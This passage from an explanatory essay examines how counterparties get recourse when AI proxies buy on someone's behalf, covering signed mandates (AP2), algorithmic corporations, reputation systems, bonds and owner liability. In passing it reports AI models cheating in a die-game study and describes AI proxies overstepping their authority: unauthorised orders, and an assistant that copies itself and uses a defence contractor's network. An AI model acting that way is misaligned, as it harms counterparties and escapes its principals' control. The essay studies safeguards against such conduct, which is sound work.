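Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, since a participant in the die game could gain at most 25 cents by cheating and faced no angry customer or lawsuit. Companies have more to gain from cheating and more to lose if caught, so they might cheat more or less than the participants did.

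### Affected people who cannot object

The students in Zurich always knew who had made the unfair choice, but Mack thought a person had written the email about her rent. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI systems that act for their users, to see whether a reader could follow an action from the permission behind it to the correction of any mistake. Most of the documents were research papers, and the rest included technical manuals and policy frameworks.

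The documents were much clearer about what the systems could do than about what happens when they get something wrong. Forty clearly described the tools a system used, and 37 described records of its actions. Thirty clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but they seldom explained how those people would learn what had happened. Six clearly described a check before an important step, and two clearly described a way to undo or repair the damage. Only one, which was about AI design in general rather than a working system, clearly described how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed. Another 28 mentioned this without enough detail.

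Suppose one of two travellers asks an AI assistant to change their joint booking, and the assistant cancels the other traveller's seat by mistake. The assistant's log may contain every message to the airline, but the second traveller has no access to it, may not know software was involved, and has no reference number to quote in a complaint.

The counts do not show how common these gaps are in practice, because the authors chose the documents for their detail and one researcher classified them all. Many of the research papers had no reason to describe a complaints procedure, and companies may have procedures that they do not publish. But an unpublished procedure is of little use to the second traveller, who is not the company's customer and would not know whom to ask.

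## Signed mandates and AI corporations: giving the counterparty recourse

A timber supplier that fills a €40,000 order from an AI proxy may not be paid, either because the proxy had no permission to place the order or because the buyer has no money. Computer scientists have mostly worked on the first problem. They propose signed mandates, which are digitally signed records of who authorised a proxy, for what and up to what limit. For the second, two law professors and a philosopher have proposed a new kind of company that AI systems would run and people would own.

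### Proving who sent the proxy

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, start from OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another, such as Google. The account provider vouches for the person. South and colleagues extend this to AI proxies with three digital tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the principal.
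- The agent-ID token identifies the proxy and can describe what it is able to do.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, links the other two. It sets out what the proxy may do, when the permission expires and where a counterparty can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

A delegation token would have shown CSX what the man with the Recovery Express email address was allowed to buy.

Ordinary software must be able to check the limits. South and colleagues consider plain language alone too imprecise for this, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" means different things in different settings. They suggest that a language model turn the user's instructions into formal rules, which the user then reviews. They admit that users may overlook subtle errors in the translation, and that people who get too many approval requests start granting them without reading them.

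### A €40,000 order, step by step

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in securely. OpenAI and Stripe have a rival scheme for purchases by AI proxies, and Visa has one that identifies such proxies to shops. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how a proxy can buy something while its user is away. Suppose the furniture maker wants 1,000 oak boards for no more than €40,000 in total. The order would go roughly like this:

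1. The proxy drafts two "open" mandates. One covers the goods: 1,000 boards of a particular type, from any of three named suppliers. The other covers the payment: at most €40,000, to one of those suppliers, by Friday.
2. A separate program with no language model in it shows both mandates to the purchasing manager. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the program signs them with her key. The mandates name the proxy's own key, so that no other software can use them.
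3. The proxy negotiates. A supplier agrees to €40 a board and signs the final order.
4. The proxy signs two "closed" mandates, one for this order and one for this payment. Both contain a hash of the order, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text.
5. The furniture maker's payment provider checks that €40,000 is within the limit and issues a credential for this payment.
6. The supplier checks that the goods and its own name match the open mandate. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order, and collects the money.
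7. The supplier and the processor send back signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make all these checks, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. A similar check removed nearly all unauthorised agreements in Liu's experiment.

If the proxy had agreed to €55 a board, the payment provider would have refused to pay €55,000, and the supplier would have found out before cutting anything. The furniture maker doesn't have to reveal its ceiling during the bargaining, because the proxy presents the mandates only after the supplier has signed the price. The check on quantity would also have caught the order for 10,000 hinges.

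AP2 forbids a proxy from reusing open mandates for a second order unless the first was rejected, but a faulty proxy might send them to two suppliers at once. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter system that reserves part of the buyer's limit before issuing a single-use credential. The first €40,000 order would use up the limit, so the second would fail.

The supplier keeps the signed order, the mandates for the goods, and its receipt, while its processor keeps the payment records. This gives the supplier evidence outside the principal's control. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records or who decides disputes. The records also omit any promise the proxy made in conversation that was not included in the signed order, such as a date for collecting the boards.

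AP2 began with cards and similar payment methods, whereas timber suppliers often give business customers 30 days to pay. A supplier that does so would have proof of the proxy's authority but would still be waiting for payment.

### Stolen keys, vague mandates and late withdrawals

A thief who steals the proxy's key and its open mandates can order only what the mandates allow. He might still have the boards delivered to his own yard, because AP2's standard limits cover the goods and the seller but not the delivery address. If he steals the manager's key, he can sign a new mandate for any amount, and it may pass all the supplier's checks.

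Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic signature counts as a company's only if it was the company's act, so the thief's signature would not normally bind the furniture maker. But UNCITRAL's 2001 model law on electronic signatures requires people to take reasonable care of their keys and to warn others promptly if someone may have stolen them, and makes them bear the legal consequences if they don't. If the furniture maker discovered the theft on Monday and warned nobody until Thursday, a supplier that relied on the key on Wednesday would have a good claim under such a law.

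AP2 also allows the company that provides the proxy to sign on the user's behalf. The supplier then has to take the provider's word that the user agreed, even though the provider's own software may have caused the problem.

A valid signature also does not show the signer's rank. Under Diplock's conditions, the person who vouches for an agent must have authority over that part of the company's business, and a junior clerk with a signing key may have none. *Provable Authority* proposes looking up the proxy's powers in the same company record that governs human staff. This check should show that the clerk could not approve a €40,000 order.

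Software cannot check an order against a mandate to "buy good oak at a sensible price". AP2 lets an unsure seller ask the user to confirm the order. If the seller goes ahead without asking, and a court applies agency rules to the proxy, the vagueness may count against the furniture maker. In Ireland v Livingston (1872), a merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and told them 50 tons more or less did not matter. They sent about 400 tons, and he refused it. The House of Lords ruled for the agents because his letter was ambiguous and they had honestly followed one reasonable reading.

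Late withdrawal is harder to deal with. Suppose the supplier checks the mandate at 11.30, the furniture maker withdraws it at noon, and the proxy accepts the supplier's price at 12.10. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and those in its examples last one hour. An hour may be enough to buy a pair of shoes, but not for a three-day negotiation over oak. *Provable Authority* proposes checking the mandate's status each time someone relies on it, so the supplier would find out at 12.10 that it had been withdrawn. If the proxy had accepted at 11.50, the contract would already exist and the withdrawal would not undo it.

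The law already protects a supplier who has no way of knowing that an agent's authority has ended. In Summers v Solomon (1857), a jeweller had regularly paid for stock that his nephew ordered for the shop. The nephew quit, ordered more jewellery in his uncle's name and ran off with it. The uncle had to pay because he had not told the supplier that his nephew no longer worked for him. A court would be less sympathetic to a timber supplier that had agreed to check a mandate and could have done so in a second.

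Proxies can also pass work to other proxies, a case AP2 leaves to future versions. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that stop the second proxy from getting wider powers than the first. It also describes a system in which a shared proxy keeps its access as long as one independent authorisation remains, so a furniture maker that cancels one permission might leave the proxy able to buy under another.

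### What a published limit does to apparent authority

South and colleagues expect counterparties to have less need for the doctrine of apparent authority when they can verify a proxy's authority. A published limit would still affect how courts apply the doctrine. If a public register shows that a proxy may spend up to €40,000, the furniture maker cannot avoid a €38,000 order by citing a secret limit of €35,000. But a supplier that has read the entry cannot claim it believed the proxy could spend €55,000.

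A supplier that never checked the register is a harder case. American courts do not generally expect people to investigate an agent's authority unless something seems wrong. A register could change that, and the supplier might be treated as having read it, just as the law treated the Merrill brothers as having read the Federal Register. English company law used to assume that anyone who dealt with a company knew the contents of its public filings. Parliament has largely abandoned that rule, and the Companies Act 2006 protects people who deal with a company in good faith even if its constitution limits the directors' powers.

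Such a rule is easier to justify when both sides use software, because an automatic check takes a fraction of a second. It would be unfair to a tenant like Mack, who had only an email from her landlord and no reason to think she should consult a register.

Two companies can also agree to check mandates. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, if the parties have agreed on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. South and colleagues compare authenticated delegation to such a procedure. A supplier that agreed to check mandates but accepted the €55,000 order without checking could therefore lose the sale.

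### Which AI made the promise?

A mandate can prove that someone authorised the proxy, but the proxy has nothing to pay with, so the supplier needs a person or company to collect from.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that it may be difficult even to establish which AI system acted. They imagine someone who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap models to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheap models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of the assistant recorded in the logs.

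A supplier could have similar trouble with a purchasing proxy. One copy might ask for a quote, another might accept it, and both might be gone by the time the supplier delivers. Copies can start out identical and then receive different instructions. Systems from several companies can work so closely that they behave like one, and a single system can have its model, memory and instructions gradually replaced until nothing of the original remains. Nobody can identify the supplier's counterparty by inspecting the models, because researchers still understand too little of what happens inside them.

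Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI system's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out a lasting AI actor with its own consistent goals so that the law can reward or punish it directly. They think the law will need both, because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their systems do. They use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to show why punishment must reach the right actor. If Anna is blamed whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty.

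The timber supplier mainly needs thin identification, because it wants its €40,000 and cares little which of 17 copies accepted the price.

### How an A-corp would work

The article's solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems would run it, but it would need identifiable human owners, and changes of ownership would take effect only once recorded publicly.

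The owner would give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which could issue more limited keys to other systems. One system might be able to read prices, while another could spend up to $100. A national register would list the A-corp's public keys and could also list what each key allows. The timber supplier's software would check the proxy's signature against the register, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine, and a transaction above the limit would fail.

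Any action signed with a valid key would count as the A-corp's own, within the limits of that key. The A-corp could not argue that one of its systems had disobeyed orders, because the law would not treat those systems as separate from it. This is better for the supplier than ordinary agency law, under which the supplier may have to prove that the proxy had apparent authority. Colony, for example, could not have blamed Olivia if Olivia had signed with a key that allowed extensions.

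Kolt objects that AI systems do not value money by default. Arbel and colleagues answer that they don't need to value it for its own sake. Any system with a goal needs computing power and other resources to reach it, so an AI manager has reason to protect the A-corp's assets and to share control only with systems that have the same goals. If it chooses badly, the A-corp will run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to act consistently and respond to the threat of damages.

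This argument is most convincing for an A-corp with years of business ahead of it. If the owner sets one up to buy a single load of oak, its AI manager has achieved its goal once the oak arrives, and the manager loses little if the A-corp then goes bankrupt.

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to use A-corps voluntarily, because customers and suppliers will want someone to sue. But they would eventually make registration compulsory for AI systems that act in public, for four reasons:

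- Victims of accidents never choose whom they deal with. A pedestrian cannot check the register before an AI-driven car hits her.
- Dishonest systems may present false credentials.
- Sometimes both sides want secrecy, as in a sale of illegal goods.
- Some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with, because checking costs money and might lose them a sale.

Businesses would also have to check the credentials of the AI systems they deal with, and might share liability for the harm if they didn't. This could burden a small oak supplier. The credential would not normally show the supplier the owner's name, although investigators could obtain it. That protects the owner's privacy, but a supplier deciding whether to give 30 days' credit needs to know who is behind the A-corp.

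### Why a bad reputation does not last

Suppliers might try to protect themselves by avoiding A-corps with a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why this fails when new identities are free. In its model, members of a large online community play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Each gains 1 if both cooperate, but a member who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2.

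If everyone has to keep the same name, people can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round, so honesty is the better strategy. If people can change names freely, a cheat can take the payoff of 2, return under a new name and cheat again, so people learn to distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick call the result "paying your dues", where established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it to earn a good reputation.

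If a tenth of the members leave each round and new ones replace them, then by the paper's formula established members must cheat the newcomers they meet about 58 per cent of the time to make a fresh start under a new name unattractive. The average gain falls only slightly, from 1 to about 0.95, but honest newcomers bear the loss. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes.

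When strangers swapped cards for the game Magic online, the one without an established reputation had to send his card first. A new A-corp might likewise have to pay for its oak before the supplier cuts it. This protects the supplier completely, but the buyer may lose its money if the boards never arrive.

As a remedy, Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in each community. An intermediary checks that nobody gets two, and encryption prevents it from learning which identifier belongs to whom. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, similarly blame most failures of accountability on how easily people can discard online identities, rather than on anonymity itself. They suggest handing out identities at parties that people must attend in person.

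A business may have good reasons to own several A-corps, so a limit of one each would be too strict. A better rule would give each owner a permanent identifier and attach the records of all its A-corps to it. If one of the furniture maker's A-corps failed to pay in May, suppliers could see this when the furniture maker registered another in June, even if they did not know the furniture maker's name.

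### Ten companies with two taxis each

The main objection to A-corps is that they could be as expendable as the proxies they are supposed to replace. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose only what they had invested. The furniture maker could put €500 into an A-corp, let it order €40,000 of oak and abandon it if the price of oak fell.

Human owners have long used companies in this way. In Walkovszky v Carlton (1966), which the article cites, a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The company that owned it had only two cabs and $10,000 of insurance, the legal minimum. Carlton, a shareholder, had allegedly divided his fleet among ten such companies. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable, and that raising the insurance minimum was up to the legislature.

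Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage owners from creating too many A-corps, and point out that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has a valuable reputation to protect, and a €500 registration fee will not deter someone who can avoid a €40,000 bill by registering an A-corp.

The article also expects suppliers to refuse large orders from A-corps that could not cover the damages, and it wants courts to be quick to hold owners liable for A-corps with too little capital. The first protection works only if the supplier can see the A-corp's accounts, and the second requires a lawsuit whose result is uncertain. The article acknowledges that an owner might take out all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. Creditors can sometimes recover such payments, but they have to trace them and sue. Competition may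 eventually eliminate badly run A-corps, as the article predicts, but the timber supplier will be among the creditors when that happens.

### What would cover a €40,000 loss?

The law could require every A-corp to start with minimum capital, such as €25,000. But a company can spend its capital on ordinary business the next day, and owners can register wherever the rules are weakest. In Centros (1999), a Danish couple avoided Denmark's minimum capital of 200,000 kroner by registering a company in Britain with £100. The European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register its branch, even though the company did no business in Britain.

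Insurance keeps the money out of the owner's reach. It suits accidental losses, such as when a proxy misquotes a price, but insurers usually won't pay for a policyholder's deliberate refusal to honour a contract. They would also have to allow for thousands of copies making the same mistake on the same day. The supplier could buy its own insurance against customers who don't pay, but it would then be paying for a risk the buyer created.

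A bond is a sum that a bank or other guarantor promises to pay if the buyer defaults. Its size depends on what the supplier could lose. If the supplier could resell €40,000 worth of boards for €25,000, it would lose €15,000. If it has cut them to a size nobody else wants, it could lose all €40,000. In that case, with €4,000 added for legal costs and interest, the bond should be €44,000, or €32,000 if the buyer has already paid a €12,000 deposit.

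This sum would compensate the supplier but might not deter the furniture maker from abandoning the order. If the price of oak fell to €30 a board, it could save €10,000 by doing so. Under the condition on *dL* that applied to treaties, a €20,000 bond is enough to deter the furniture maker if it has an even chance of losing the bond, but a one-in-five chance requires a €50,000 bond.

The bond also has to be reserved for this order. Suppose the A-corp has €5,000 left and owes three timber suppliers €40,000 each, while its owner has €300,000. The table shows what each supplier would recover, ignoring legal costs.

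| Protection | Each supplier recovers |
|---|---|
| The A-corp's remaining €5,000 | €1,667 |
| Minimum capital of €25,000, if the A-corp still has all of it | €8,333 |
| One €40,000 bond for all creditors, plus the remaining €5,000 | €15,000 |
| A separate €40,000 bond for each order | €40,000 |
| The owner's liability for the A-corp's debts | €40,000 |

A register could reserve part of an A-corp's bond for each order, as *Provable Authority* does with a spending limit, so that the A-corp couldn't promise the same bond to several suppliers.

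Someone must also decide when the guarantor pays. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds only in a footnote and prefer entry fees, partly because a bond needs a central authority to judge whether its owner has misbehaved. Commercial bonds often avoid this by requiring the bank to pay on demand, but that lets dishonest claimants collect too. In Edward Owen Engineering v Barclays Bank (1978), an English company had agreed to supply greenhouses to Libyan customers, who failed to arrange payment as promised but still demanded money under the bond. The English Court of Appeal held that the bank had to pay because there was no clear proof of fraud.

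Bonds need not cost much. If a bank charged 2 per cent a year, a €44,000 bond for three months would cost €220. But the bank will want to be sure it can recover the €44,000 from the buyer, so a new business may have to deposit the whole sum. Friedman and Resnick found a similar problem with entry fees, which can be too high for poorer members and still too low to deter richer ones.

### Making the owner pay

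The simplest alternative is to hold the principal liable, as courts and legislators already do in most of the cases about users and makers of AI. The furniture maker chose the proxy, set its limit and wanted the oak. If the order is in the furniture maker's own name, the supplier can pursue all the furniture maker's assets, and no new kind of company is needed. An A-corp could make the supplier's position worse by putting a company with €5,000 between the supplier and an owner with €300,000.

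Arbel and colleagues reply that liability does little to deter owners who had no practical way to prevent the harm, and may seem unfair to them. The argument is reasonable for the hacked network in their story, whose owner had agreed only to a faster connection. It is much weaker for a purchase within a limit the owner approved, because a furniture maker that lets its proxy spend €40,000 has accepted that it may have to pay that much.

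The authors are open to making owners more liable if experience shows it is needed. They accept that an owner who authorises an A-corp to negotiate on the owner's behalf is bound under agency law, so a supplier should check whether the A-corp is buying for itself or for its owner. The law could also make owners guarantee every contract within the limit they publish. The furniture maker would then owe up to €40,000 on this order, but would not lose its workshop over an accident caused by the A-corp. Before lending to a small company, banks often ask its owners for a similar guarantee.

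Holding the principal liable does not help the supplier if the principal is bankrupt, lives where the supplier cannot sue or has hidden its identity. In those cases the supplier needs a bond or payment in advance. A business selling €40,000 of oak can insist on that, but a tenant can't ask her landlord for a bond before she believes an email about the rent. Mack already knew who her landlord was, so she would have learned nothing new from a register of AI companies. A signed mandate might have helped her if it had shown whether Olivia was allowed to postpone an eviction.
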